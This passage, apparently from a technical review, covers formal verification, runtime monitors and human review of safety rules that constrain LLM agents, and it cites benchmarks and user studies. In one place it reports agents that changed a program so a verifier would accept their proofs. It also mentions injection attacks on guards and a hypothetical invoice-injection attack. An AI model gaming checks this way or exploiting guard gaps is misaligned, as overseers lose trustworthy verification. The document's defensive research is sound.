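A Soteria plan resembles a flowchart. Each step may call a tool, and conditions on the results decide which step comes next. Every tool has a contract, which states what must be true before a call (the precondition) and what will be true afterwards (the postcondition). Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then checks three properties:

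- **Tool contracts.** Every call in the plan meets the tool's precondition.
- **Progress.** The agent can reach every step, and at every branch at least one condition is true, so the plan has no dead ends.
- **Policy.** Every path through the plan obeys the policy rules.

The paper's example is a plan that looks up a flight reservation and cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. The policy also requires the agent to confirm, before any cancellation, that the customer has not already flown. The verifier keeps a log of the calls on each path through the plan. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the log contains a cancel call but no check for completed flights. Because that path breaks the rule, Soteria rejects the plan and reports the broken rule to the agent.

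Soteria would also reject a plan to back up the folder and then delete it when the disk is full, because the backup tool's precondition would require free space and the verifier could not show that there is any. This would not prove that every other plan fails. The agent gets eight more attempts, after which Soteria uses the best partly verified plan it has.

A proof about a plan helps only if the agent follows the plan. Soteria normally lets the agent depart from the plan, so a separate monitor checks each call against the rules during the run. He et al. added these parts one by one on 50 airline tasks and measured the share of runs with no violations.

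| | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 54% |
| Verified plan | 80% | 56% |
| Verified plan built from reusable parts | 80% | 58% |
| The same, with the monitor | 100% | 100% |

The monitor accounts for most of the improvement in compliance. The plan helps mainly by showing the agent another way forward after a block. Across all 207 tasks and four models, the full system had no violations, while no other method scored above 93% on any benchmark. The researchers did not compare Soteria with Agent-C.

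Each reusable part covers a standard procedure, such as a refund, that Soteria has already verified. These parts made plans easier to prove. With them, 65 of 68 planning attempts produced a fully verified plan within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the next step in a fully verified plan. In the paper's example, a customer asks to cancel one reservation and look up another. The lookup is harmless, but strict mode blocks it because the plan doesn't include it.

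The proofs are valid only if the contracts describe the tools accurately. If a tool returns a result that breaks its contract, Soteria stops the run because the proof is no longer reliable. Plans also cannot contain ordinary loops, which rules out a step such as "keep trying until the upload succeeds".

### SEVerA and VeriGuard: proving the code

Agent-C and Soteria both have to watch a language model whose next action nobody can predict. *SEVerA* takes another approach, in which a model writes the agent as a program and a verifier checks the program before anyone uses it. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, require the program f to satisfy

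∀x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x))

For every input x that meets the precondition Φ, the output f(x) must meet the postcondition Ψ.

The program calls language models, so the proof has to hold for any output they produce. SEVerA wraps each model call in a contract. If the model's output breaks the contract, the wrapper rejects it and calls the model again. If the model keeps failing, the wrapper returns a fallback that the verifier has already proved acceptable.

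The proof therefore remains valid if a developer retrains the model, unlike a limit based on clean runs. SEVerA uses this property to fine-tune the models after the proof, improving their performance without risking a violation. The fine-tuning matters because Banerjee and colleagues found that many programs that met the specification did poorly at their tasks.

They report no violations in four kinds of work: verifying programs, writing mathematical expressions, fitting formulas to data and simulated customer service. For customer service, the postcondition uses Agent-C's checker, so the guarantee is only as good as the Agent-C rules behind it.

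*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies formal proof to the guard instead of the agent. A language model turns a request in ordinary language into a guard written in Python and a separate set of formal constraints. Another step looks for ambiguities and resolves them by asking the user, or by picking the most plausible reading if no user is available. After automated tests, the Nagini verifier tries to prove that the guard meets the constraints. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and revises the code.

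VeriGuard's measured benefits came mostly from the steps before the proof. In one benchmark, attacks succeeded about half the time against an undefended agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate fell to about 10% once VeriGuard had generated a guard, and later steps brought it to 0% before the formal proof. Asking a language model to judge each action also stopped every attack, so the benchmark was too easy to show whether the proof makes a guard more secure.

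VeriGuard's proof also doesn't ensure that the guard receives correct inputs during use. A language model extracts these inputs, such as a list of email recipients, from the agent's text. In an example from VeriGuard's own prompt, the text gives one recipient's name but no address, yet the extracted list includes an address for her. A guard against emailing people outside the company would then check a made-up address, and could reach the wrong verdict even if its code were correct.

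### AgentLTL: checking one trace at a time

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, check traces against written procedures. Their language builds on linear temporal logic, in which G means "at every step" and F means "now or at some later step". The rule

G(search → F cite)

requires the agent to follow every search with a citation. Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score for a trace is

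C = 1 − (weight of broken rules) / (weight of all rules)

This result is exact for the trace in question, but it is weaker than the others because it proves nothing about the agent's next run.

AgentLTL can also check each call before it happens, but it leaves some rules for a final check. The rule above cannot fail until the run ends, because an agent that searches without citing anything may still add a citation later. A rule that requires a backup before a deletion can be checked before each call, because the first deletion without a backup breaks it permanently.

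Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 types of procedure, with 360 runs per model in each setting. In one setting, AgentLTL blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent repeated it unchanged. Compliance improved for five of the seven models, while two strong models did slightly worse. In another setting, AgentLTL ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Four of the models had their worst results in this setting because they had no chance to recover.

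Neither setting is quite a hard constraint the way the deletion rule is. In the first setting, an agent that repeated a dangerous deletion would succeed. The experiment is better evidence about how models respond to warnings than about how well formal rules prevent harm.

### Obeying a rule and having the right rule

All these systems can show that an agent, a plan or a piece of code obeys a rule, but none can prove that the rule is right. The two claims are easy to confuse because both sound like "the agent is verified as safe".

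The Agent-C version of the deletion rule has a mistake of this kind. It requires an earlier listing that found the folder empty, but sets no limit on how old that listing can be. If the agent lists an empty folder, saves photographs in it and then deletes the folder, the trace obeys the rule at every step. Agent-C allows the deletion and the photographs are lost, even though Agent-C's theorems still hold. A better rule would check whether the folder is empty at the moment of deletion.

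One of Soteria's airline rules has a similar weakness. It requires a refund amount to derive from the customer's reservation, which stops the agent from inventing a number. The check traces which data went into the amount but not what the agent did with that data. A refund of twice the ticket price would therefore be allowed, unless another rule or the refund tool's contract limited the amount.

Agents can also exploit a rule that is slightly wrong. Banerjee and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents had to add notes to a program so that a verifier could prove it correct. Some agents changed the program to make the proof easier. The verifier accepted their proofs, which were valid but applied to the changed program instead of the original. Checks that compared the text of the two programs missed the changes.

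A formally verified guard can also block legitimate actions. On a benchmark of web tasks with rules about what each user may do, VeriGuard's precision ranged from 91% to 95% depending on the model, so 5% to 9% of the actions it blocked were legitimate. Some of these errors may have come from the extracted inputs and others from the rules.

### Translating plain language into logic

Many rules go wrong when they are translated from ordinary language into formulas. People write policies in ordinary language, and reflections on failed runs are usually in ordinary language too, so a solver can't check either until they are translated. Language models increasingly do this translation.

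Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and call translation into a formal language the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL is a language for describing a planning problem, including the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal.

These figures may not apply to a single learned rule, which is usually shorter than a full planning problem. The review also gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest rating for certainty, because each rests on only one or two studies in narrow fields. More generally, models often produce formulas that are grammatically valid but don't mean what was intended, and a solver will accept these without reporting an error.

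*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a reversed "greater than" sign. The new formula is still satisfiable, so the solver returns the same verdict for the correct and incorrect versions. In the deletion rule, the same mistake could turn "Ask the user before deleting more than 100 files" into a rule that asks only before deleting fewer than 100 files.

If a correct version exists, a solver can compare it with the translation by looking for a case that satisfies one formula but not the other. If there is no such case, the two are equivalent. The paper uses this test to label examples, then trains a model on them to score new translations that have no correct version to compare against. The score is a prediction, so it can help find errors but can't prove that a translation is correct.

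Errors also appear in carefully written rules. In an example from Agent-C, the policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. Kamath and colleagues call their formula a faithful translation of this policy, but it accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, although the refund tool may check this separately.

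Another of Agent-C's example rules is too strict. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the printed rule for viewing an order accepts only the email check. Unless the full set of rules also covers identification by name and postcode, Agent-C would block a customer who had followed the policy.

Combining rules can also introduce mistakes. Suppose the developer wants the agent to list a folder, then back it up, then delete it. The developer might write one rule that requires a backup before every deletion and another that requires a listing before every backup. The second rule would also apply to a nightly backup that deletes nothing. Kamath and colleagues warn that joining "before" rules in this way demands more than the author intended.

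Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into rules. With those rules, an agent using Qwen3-8B obeyed the policy in every run and completed 42.1% of the tasks, the same results as with the hand-written rules. This is encouraging, but the test used only ordinary customers, and a missing rule might not matter until someone tried to exploit it. The model's rules also included unnecessary checks that the hand-written rules did not.

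A language model translated the policy into Soteria's rules, which He and colleagues then checked against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of the three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When they later audited the results, they found and corrected wrong and missing rules, but they don't say how many. The reported 100% compliance is with the corrected rules, so it does not show how the system would have done with the rules that passed the first review.

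Elkoussy and Perez avoid translation by writing rules directly in terms of tool calls. In their experiments, a program that already had the correct sequence of calls produced the rules. A developer facing a new failure has no such sequence and has to work out the right formula by hand.

A rule learned from a failure is harder to check than any of these because there is no policy document to compare it with. The written lesson may be wrong, and an exact translation would preserve the mistake. None of these systems learned its rules from an agent's failures, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well formal checks would work on such rules.

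A solver can still help clarify what a lesson means. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* uses a solver to compare formal translations of the same sentence, and treats persistent disagreement between them as a sign that the sentence is ambiguous. It then uses a case where the translations differ to help clarify the wording.

"Back up a folder before deleting it" could mean that any earlier backup is enough, or that the backup must include the latest changes. A solver would find a case where the two readings disagree, such as a backup on Monday, an edit on Tuesday and a deletion on Wednesday. The developer can then ask the user whether the agent should be allowed to delete the folder in that case. But if every formal translation of the rule makes the same mistake, the solver will find no disagreement and the developer won't know to ask.

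## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

A solver can prove that the deletion rule blocks every non-empty folder, and a replay can count how often it would have done so. Neither can show whether people want the agent to leave every non-empty folder alone. Answering that question is part of what software engineers call validation, which checks that a product does what its users need. Verification checks only that the product meets its stated requirements. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a study of people checking robots' rules, cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in implementing them.

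Reviewers can use knowledge that isn't in the traces. The owner of the computer knows which photographs have no other copy, and a developer knows which folders are easy to rebuild. People can also recognise a plan that can't work. AIR's detection rules include steps for repairing the harm, and Xiao and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes wrote impractical ones, such as "restore deleted file", which would pass an automated format check. They give this as one of their reasons for having people validate and correct model-written rules.

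### A review in Agent Gym

Omran and colleagues describe a full review procedure for Agent Gym. For the invoice that the agent wrongly rejected because the hours were on a second page, an invoice expert would open the case and see the agent's decision, the result of each validation stage, the data the agent extracted and any earlier corrections. The expert would then write a comment such as "The hours are on page two, so don't reject this."

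A language model drafts a rule from the comment, the case, the existing rules and the company's written business rules. After the automated checks, the expert sees the draft, a report of which sampled invoices it matches and which it doesn't, and a warning if unintended matches remain.

The expert can approve the rule or ask for changes, and every revised version goes through the automated checks again. No rule takes effect without a person's approval. Once the expert approves, a program checks for conflicts with existing rules, backs up the whole set and saves the new rule. The record includes who approved the rule, when, for which cases, and which section of the business rules it relates to. If the rule later causes problems, someone can switch it off without deleting this history.

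The expert sees the rule only after the model has tried to remove its matches with other invoices, which limits what the expert can contribute. An invoice specialist could easily tell which of those invoices need the same correction. If the expert asks for a broader rule, that rule goes through the same narrowing process. It would be better to show the expert the matches first and ask which ones need the correction.

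Omran and colleagues expect experts to spot wrong assumptions quickly when they read a plain-language description of how a system behaves. They report no study of reviewers, so Agent Gym offers a sensible procedure but no evidence of how many bad rules reviewers would stop.

### What practitioners thought of AutoSpec's rules

Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners about learned rules. All had more than a year's experience developing or deploying machine-learning systems. They were given four scenarios, two with coding agents and two with household robots. Each scenario included a trace, its correct label (safe or unsafe), and two explanations of a verdict on the trace, one from AutoSpec's rules and the other from a language model that classified traces after seeing labelled examples. Participants rated both methods from 1 to 5.

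| Rating | AutoSpec rules | Language-model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how easy it is to see why the method reached its verdict) | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Actionability (how easy it is to change the method to improve it) | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust (confidence in using it in production) | 4.80 | 2.77 |

Participants preferred AutoSpec in 101 of 120 comparisons and rated the two equally in the other 19. Their comments help explain the gap in actionability. They could point to the predicate that had fired in a rule and propose a small, exact edit, but they could not be sure whether changing the classifier's prompt would affect its other verdicts.

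This is good evidence that practitioners like working with explicit rules, but not that they can detect a bad one, because the researchers gave them the correct label and asked for opinions. To measure detection, the researchers would have had to hide the label, include some faulty rules and count how many the participants rejected. They also don't report testing the edits that participants proposed.

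The high trust rating could even be a concern, because reviewers who trust a rule they can read may not look as hard for cases it gets wrong.

### Can people tell a bad rule from a good one?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, measured detection directly, using a simulated robot's rules, written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating what must be true and when. The 62 participants came from a volunteer pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and from formal methods research groups. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods after the researchers lowered some self-ratings that the participants' explanations did not support.

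Each participant saw 30 games of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red player, and a set of rules limited the plans it could follow. Participants had to decide whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed them would win. Otherwise, they could answer that no plan could obey the rules, or that some plan could obey them and still lose.

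For example, a set of rules might require the blue team to reach the flag within 20 steps but not to bring it home. The team could follow these rules and still lose, so the rules would be invalid.

Participants answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was better than random guessing among three answers, which would score 33%, but worse than answering "valid" every time, which would have scored about 50% because half of the rule sets were valid.

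Participants usually recognized valid rules, but they also usually accepted rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the Agent-C version of the deletion rule. They may see that the rule works when the agent lists an empty folder and then deletes it, but never consider a run in which files are added to the folder between the two steps.

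Siu and colleagues showed participants some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats. Participants preferred the text, so a format that people like may not help them find errors.

Familiarity with formal methods was only weakly associated with higher scores. Participants who knew the subject were very confident in both their correct and incorrect answers. The others were only slightly more confident when they were correct. A reviewer's confidence would therefore be a poor guide to whether a rule is safe to enforce.

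These results may not transfer directly to an agent's guard. Participants had to consider every possible plan in an unfamiliar game, which is harder than reading a rule such as "Never delete a non-empty folder." They also earned money for correct answers but lost nothing for wrong ones, whereas a reviewer at work may face consequences for approving a rule that fails. Even so, the study is evidence against the common assumption that people who can read a rule can also check it. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic made a system easier for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

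### How people misread temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied where the misunderstandings come from. They began the project after a speaker at a research talk made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic, the language AgentLTL builds on, and nobody in the audience noticed. They used answers from 90 students to find questions that exposed misunderstandings, then gave such questions to 57 more students, 29 researchers with prior exposure to the logic, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

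The table shows how often answers were wrong. For the last task, the percentages are calculated from the paper's counts of answers that showed a misconception.

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Decide whether a trace obeys a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

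People who wrote formulas often left out G, the "at every step" operator. Without it, a formula such as

delete → empty

applies only to the first step of a run. If the agent lists a folder first and deletes it at step 2, the rule has nothing to say about the deletion. The version that covers the whole run is G(delete → empty). The two look almost the same on the page, and both read naturally as "If the agent deletes a folder, it is empty."

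About half of the 57 students also misunderstood "until". In this logic, "x until y" means that y must eventually happen and x must hold up to that point, and these students missed the first requirement. A run in which the user never confirms would therefore violate the rule "keep the folder until the user confirms", even if the agent never touches the folder. A reviewer who reads "until" in the everyday sense would not expect this.

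The lower error rates for traces suggest that people find it easier to judge a specific run than to state what a formula means in general. The comparison is rough because the questions differed between tasks, and someone who misunderstands a formula can still guess a yes-or-no answer correctly. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace questions, they found that people had more trouble recognising traces that broke the formula than traces that satisfied it, a sign of the same bias towards approval.

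A reviewer who corrects a faulty formula by hand is writing a formula, the task that people got wrong most often. The corrected rule therefore needs to go through replay and any formal checks again, as Agent Gym requires for revisions.

### Making reviewers work through examples

If people approve rules because they stop at the first good example, making them look for more might help. Hurley and colleagues tested this with 55 participants in a follow-up to Siu's experiment, using a simpler game. Siu was one of the researchers, so the follow-up is not an independent replication. Each participant judged ten sets of rules, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid.

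One group only had to say whether the rules were valid. The other two also had to support their answers by moving the robot around the map. To call the rules valid, they had to produce three winning runs that obeyed the rules, and to call them invalid, one losing run that did. One of these two groups also got automatic feedback on whether their runs obeyed the rules.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
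| Answer only | 62% |
| Examples required | 66% |
| Examples required, with feedback | 67% |

The differences were not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 65%, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but poor for a safety check. The 65% is not evidence of progress since the earlier study, because participants chose between two answers instead of three.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Its statistics imply that the comparison included 45 people, and if the groups were about the same size, the five-point gap between the first and last groups is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a 6-point loss to a 16-point gain. The scoring also put the feedback group at a slight disadvantage. Its members could give up and guess after three failed attempts to produce a run, but the researchers counted every such guess as wrong.

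The requirement may also have been part of the problem. Three winning runs do not show that a losing run is impossible, and a participant could produce them without ever looking for a failure. Three correctly blocked deletions would be similarly weak evidence that the deletion rule works. Asking the reviewer to spend a few minutes trying to break the rule might work better, but Hurley and colleagues did not test that instruction separately.

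### What this accuracy would mean for rules

A developer can't judge how useful a review is from its average accuracy, because approving a bad rule and rejecting a good one have different consequences. The table compares two imaginary reviewers who each see 100 candidate rules, 20 of them bad. The first correctly judges 65% of the good rules and 65% of the bad ones. The second leans towards approval and correctly judges 85% of the good rules and 45% of the bad ones. Both would score 65% on a test with equal numbers of good and bad rules.

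| | No lean | Leans towards approval |
|---|---|---|
| Good rules approved | 52 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Bad rules approved | 7 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Share of approved rules that are bad | 12% | 14% |

Without review, 20% of the enforced rules would be bad. Both reviewers lower that share, but many bad rules still get through. The first reviewer also rejects 28 good rules, each of which might have prevented a repeat of a known failure.

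Experts working carefully with a written policy would probably do better than these figures, but they also miss errors, as the later audit of Soteria's rules showed. Human review is therefore useful as one check among several, but it would be a weak replacement for replay or a formal check.

### A review sheet

A reviewer needs more than the rule's text. The sheet below is a proposal based on these studies, filled in for a version of the deletion rule that exempts build folders. The last column gives the evidence that each item helps reviewers find errors.

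| Item | Entry for the deletion rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | Stop the agent from deleting a folder that contains anything, unless it is a build folder | Siu and colleagues tested English versions and found no significant gain in accuracy |
| Code | `deletes(f) and not empty(f) and not build(f)` | People in Greenman and colleagues' study misread 15% to 24% of formulas |
| Cases it changes | Blocks the deletion of the photographs, but also of old downloads that the user wanted to remove | People judged single traces more accurately than formulas, but showing cases beside a rule has no direct test |
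| Nearest permitted case | Allows the deletion of a folder named "build" that holds photographs | No direct test |
| Original failure | The trace in which the agent deleted the photographs, with the harmful step marked | No direct test |

A rule's plain-language description needs to match its code. If a model writes the two separately, the reviewer may approve a description that differs from what the guard enforces. Generating the description from the code with a fixed template would avoid this, though the result may be less pleasant to read. Functions such as `build(f)` also need a short explanation, because the reviewer can't judge the exception without knowing how the guard recognises a build folder.

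The cases should include blocks that look wrong as well as blocks that look right, and replay can supply both. A reviewer who sees only the prevented accident has little reason to object, but one who sees that the rule also blocks deleting old downloads may ask whether the user should be able to approve a deletion.

The nearest permitted case is an action that is almost the same as a blocked one but that the guard allows. If a rule joins its conditions with AND, a developer can find such cases by changing one condition at a time. The rule above has three conditions, so there are three cases to consider:

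- The agent empties the folder by moving its files elsewhere, so the guard no longer sees a deletion.
- The folder is empty, and deleting it does no harm.
- The folder counts as a build folder, but someone has saved photographs in it.

The first and third show possible missed violations, which would not appear in a list of blocked actions. This item is untested, but it addresses the weakness that Siu and colleagues found, because it shows a possible failure to people who might not look for one.

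Seeing the original failure lets the reviewer check whether the rule addresses the real cause, but a vivid failure may make any rule against it seem necessary. Showing the reviewer the rule and its cases before describing the failure might reduce this effect, although that order is untested.

### Asking people to choose between cases

Siu and colleagues suggest changing the question reviewers answer as well as the information they see. A system could show several rules and ask which is right, instead of asking whether one rule is valid. A reviewer who leans towards approval can't just answer yes when asked to choose. For the deletion rule, one version could block deleting any non-empty folder, while another blocks only deletions that the user can't undo.

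*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method that goes further by not requiring the user to read formulas at all. The user labels traces as acceptable or unacceptable and, where possible, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. If each question split the remaining candidates in half, 20 correct labels would be enough to pick one formula out of a million.

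The method suits people who know what they want but can't write it in logic. But a single wrong label removes the formula the user intended, and someone who mislabels one trace in 20 has only a 36% chance of getting 20 labels right in a row. A practical version would need to repeat some questions or tolerate a few contradictions. Even with perfect labels, the user can choose only among the system's candidate formulas.

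### When approval becomes routine

The main argument against relying on review is that people who approve many requests may stop reading them, a problem often called approval fatigue. It is a particular risk for systems that learn from everyday permission requests, in which an agent asks the user before acting. AutoSpec is meant to be one of these systems, but Ma and colleagues don't report how often users approve requests or how often those approvals are mistaken.

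In AutoSpec, habitual, careless approvals would let individual actions through and might also gradually loosen the rules. If a user approves a dangerous deletion that a rule had flagged, the trace enters the data as safe and the rule appears to have raised a false alarm. AutoSpec could then add an exception to the rule.

A high approval rate alone would not prove that users are careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 are dangerous. A careful user who rejects exactly those 20 has an approval rate of 98%. A user who rejects 20 at random has the same rate but approves nearly all the dangerous requests. To tell the two users apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

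Approval rates for single actions would also be weak evidence of how well people review rules. A permission request interrupts a task that the user wants to finish, which encourages a quick yes. A reviewer can examine a candidate rule later, using replay results, and will usually see far fewer rules than a user sees requests. But a rule is more abstract than a single command, and a mistake in a rule affects every action the rule applies to.

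Developers can measure reviewers' attention by planting a few rules they know are faulty and counting how many the reviewers reject. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, a reviewer who catches all of 10 planted rules could still miss up to 26% of similar faults. The planted rules need to resemble real mistakes, such as an exception that is slightly too wide, and the software must keep them from ever reaching the guard.

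Automated checks can reduce the reviewer's workload by removing rules that never fire or that block too much. They also make bad rules rarer among those that remain, so a reviewer may see dozens of good rules in a row and expect the next one to be good too. Siu and colleagues point out that real users, unlike the participants in their experiment, will have such expectations about a system, and that nobody yet knows how these expectations interact with the tendency to approve.

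## Extra safeguards for high-impact rules

Replay, formal checks and human review all let some bad rules through. Meta-Policy Reflexion (Wu et al.) recommends more verification for high-impact rules, but it doesn't explain how to identify these rules or what the extra verification should involve.

A rule is high-impact if its false blocks or missed violations would cause serious harm or be hard to reverse. To judge this, a developer needs to estimate how much harm each kind of error would do, how often the rule applies, and whether anyone can undo the result.

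### Estimating the cost of errors

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and one of these actions does harm that costs 50,000. A guard catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. Its expected net benefit per day is

hrL − (N − h)fc

Here N is the number of actions, h is the number of harmful actions, r is the share of harmful actions that the guard catches, and L is the cost of one harmful action. f is the false-block rate, and c is the cost of one false block.

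Each day, the guard prevents 0.9 × 50,000 = 45,000 of harm and makes about 50 false blocks. A false block might cause 5 of harm if someone has to delete a build folder by hand, or 2,000 if it delays an important order.

| | False block costs 5 | False block costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented per day | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Cost of false blocks per day | about 250 | about 100,000 |
| Net result per day | gain of about 44,750 | loss of about 55,000 |
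| False-block rate at which the guard breaks even | 90% | 0.23% |

The guard is equally accurate in both columns, so accuracy alone isn't enough to decide whether to enforce a rule. A fixed acceptance threshold also ignores what the blocked actions are worth. MetaAct's replay gate, for example, lets a rule block up to 15% of effective actions. If all the actions in this example were effective, a rule that blocked 15% of them would cost about 7,500 a day in the first column and 3 million in the second.

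The result also depends on how often the rule applies. If the guard checks only folder deletions, and there are 100 of those a day including the harmful one, it wrongly blocks about one every two days. Even if each false block costs 2,000, the total is only about 1,000 a day, so the guard is well worth having. Restricting a rule to fewer actions can help more than making it slightly more accurate.

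A guard prevents less harm when someone can undo the damage. Suppose deleted folders go to a trash folder, and restoring one takes a few minutes of work that costs 50. A guard over all 10,000 actions would then prevent 45 of harm a day but cause at least 250 of harm a day through false blocks, so the trash folder would be the better protection.

False blocks can be hard to reverse too. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent partway through a multi-step transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, an agent might move customer records to a new database, and a guard might then block the step that points the company's website to the new database.

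Developers will rarely know how often harm occurs, but a rough range may be enough. If the harmful action happened once a month instead of once a day, the guard would prevent about 1,500 of harm a day. That is still more than the 250 cost of false blocks when they are cheap. When they are expensive, the guard loses money at either rate. The calculation is less helpful for losses such as family photographs, which have no meaningful price.

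### Edits that loosen a rule

Adding an exception to a rule may look like routine maintenance, but unlike adding a rule that only blocks actions, it can remove existing protection.

Ma and colleagues give an example in which AutoSpec starts with a rule against all destructive file operations. If people label some blocked deletions of temporary files as safe, AutoSpec can add an exception:

r₁ = destructive_os_inst ∧ ¬is_temp_file

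The labels show only that those particular deletions were harmless, not that every file the predicate classifies as temporary is safe to delete. If `is_temp_file` only checked whether the path contained "tmp", the exception would remove protection from photographs saved in a folder with that name.

Ma and colleagues call this kind of edit "tightening", although it makes the guard block less. A reviewer who saw "tightened" in a change log could easily think the guard now blocks more.

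The next table shows how F1, the score that AutoSpec uses to accept edits, can rise while a guard becomes more expensive. It assumes that a developer tests a deletion rule on 100 harmful and 100 harmless deletions, then uses it on 100 deletions a day, one of them harmful. It also assumes that a missed violation costs 50,000 and a false block costs 5.

| | Before the exception | After the exception |
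|---|---|---|
| Harmful deletions caught in testing | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless deletions blocked in testing | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Expected cost of errors per day | about 2,600 | about 5,000 |

The exception removes three quarters of the false blocks, which users would probably welcome, but it also doubles the number of missed violations. It therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as a new rule, including tests on harmful actions that fit the exception. Disabling or deleting a rule needs the same scrutiny.

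A formal check can identify edits that loosen a guard. Amazon Web Services has released a tool that does this for Cedar, its language for writing access policies. According to *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the tool translates two sets of policies into formulas and uses a solver to compare every request they could allow. It reports whether the new set is equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, meaning each set allows some requests that the other does not.

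AWS demonstrates the tool on a photo-sharing app. A developer splits one long policy into three shorter ones that appear to mean the same thing. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because a general ban on opening private files now stops owners from viewing their own private photos.

In AutoSpec's deletion example, a later edit adds a branch for deletions made with Python's `shutil.rmtree` function:

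r₂ = r₁ ∨ uses_shutil_rmtree

Unlike the original rule, r₂ allows the deletion of temporary files, but it also blocks some deletions that the original missed. Neither version is stricter in every case, and a single score would not show the loosening. AutoSpec can combine loosening and tightening edits in one candidate, so a reviewer needs to see them separately. The new branch also has no exception for temporary files, so it would bring back some of the false blocks.

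A developer could require a second approval for every edit that the comparison classifies as more permissive or incomparable. The comparison would show that the exception allows more deletions, but not whether the predicate recognises temporary files correctly. AutoSpec's rules are also not written in Cedar, so someone would have to translate them or build a similar tool for them.

### Approval and separation of duties

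The table below lists the main safeguards for a high-impact rule. They address different failures, so a developer may need several of them.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal check | Rules that trap the agent, or an edit that allows more than intended | The logical description may leave out an important fact |
| Second approver | A bad rule taking effect through one person's mistake or dishonesty | Both approvers may overlook the same fault |
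| Separation of duties | A person changing the core policy to justify a rule they proposed | A harmful rule may still fit the policy |
| Log-only mode | Unexpected false blocks in live work | The agent can still do harm during the trial |
| Gradual rollout | A fault reaching every user at once | Rare harms may not appear in a small group |
| Backup and rollback | A bad rule staying in force | Rollback doesn't repair harm already done |

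Agent Gym, the invoice system, has two tiers of approval. An invoice expert can approve a correction rule for particular cases. Several stakeholders must give administrative approval for permanent changes to the agent's logic or to its "constitution", the files that describe the business rules and the agent's work. Omran and colleagues say this separation is meant to prevent "malicious rule injection" and unauthorised policy changes.

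In a hypothetical attack, an employee could ask the system to accept every invoice from a friend's company. A supplier could also hide instructions in an invoice to influence the model that drafts the rule. Agent Gym gives that model the written business rules for reference and uses the same rules to check the agent's decisions. Someone who could change both the correction rule and the business rules could therefore make a fraudulent correction look legitimate.

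The upper tier would not stop the employee's rule, because a single expert can approve a correction for a particular vendor. Omran and colleagues suggest that an administrator or senior manager should also approve some rules, but they don't specify which ones. It would be better to choose them by the likely harm from an error than by the type of file being changed, because a narrow rule that causes rejected invoices to be paid could do more damage than a small edit to the core policy.

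A second approver helps most if the two people make different mistakes. If each approves 35% of bad rules and their errors are independent, both will approve about 12% of them. But if each approves 65% of good rules, both will approve only about 42% of those, so requiring two approvals for every rule would discard many useful ones.

Two approvers may also miss the same faults, since participants in the *STL* study tended to overlook the same kind. Giving the approvers different tasks might help. One could judge whether the rule matches what users want, while the other looks for a harmful action that the rule allows.

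For managing rules after approval, Agent Gym already has backups and a switch for disabling each rule, but it still lacks review queues, performance tracking for individual rules and a policy for retiring old ones. Omran and colleagues propose recording how often each rule matches and whether its corrections prove right, and flagging rules that have not matched for a long time. Without those records, a bad rule could stay in force because nobody knows it needs rolling back.

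They also plan to move frequently used corrections into the agent's permanent logic, which the current version doesn't do automatically. A rule may match often because it fixes a common mistake or because it is too broad. Its corrections therefore need checking before the move, especially because they would be harder to undo afterwards.

### Log-only mode in practice

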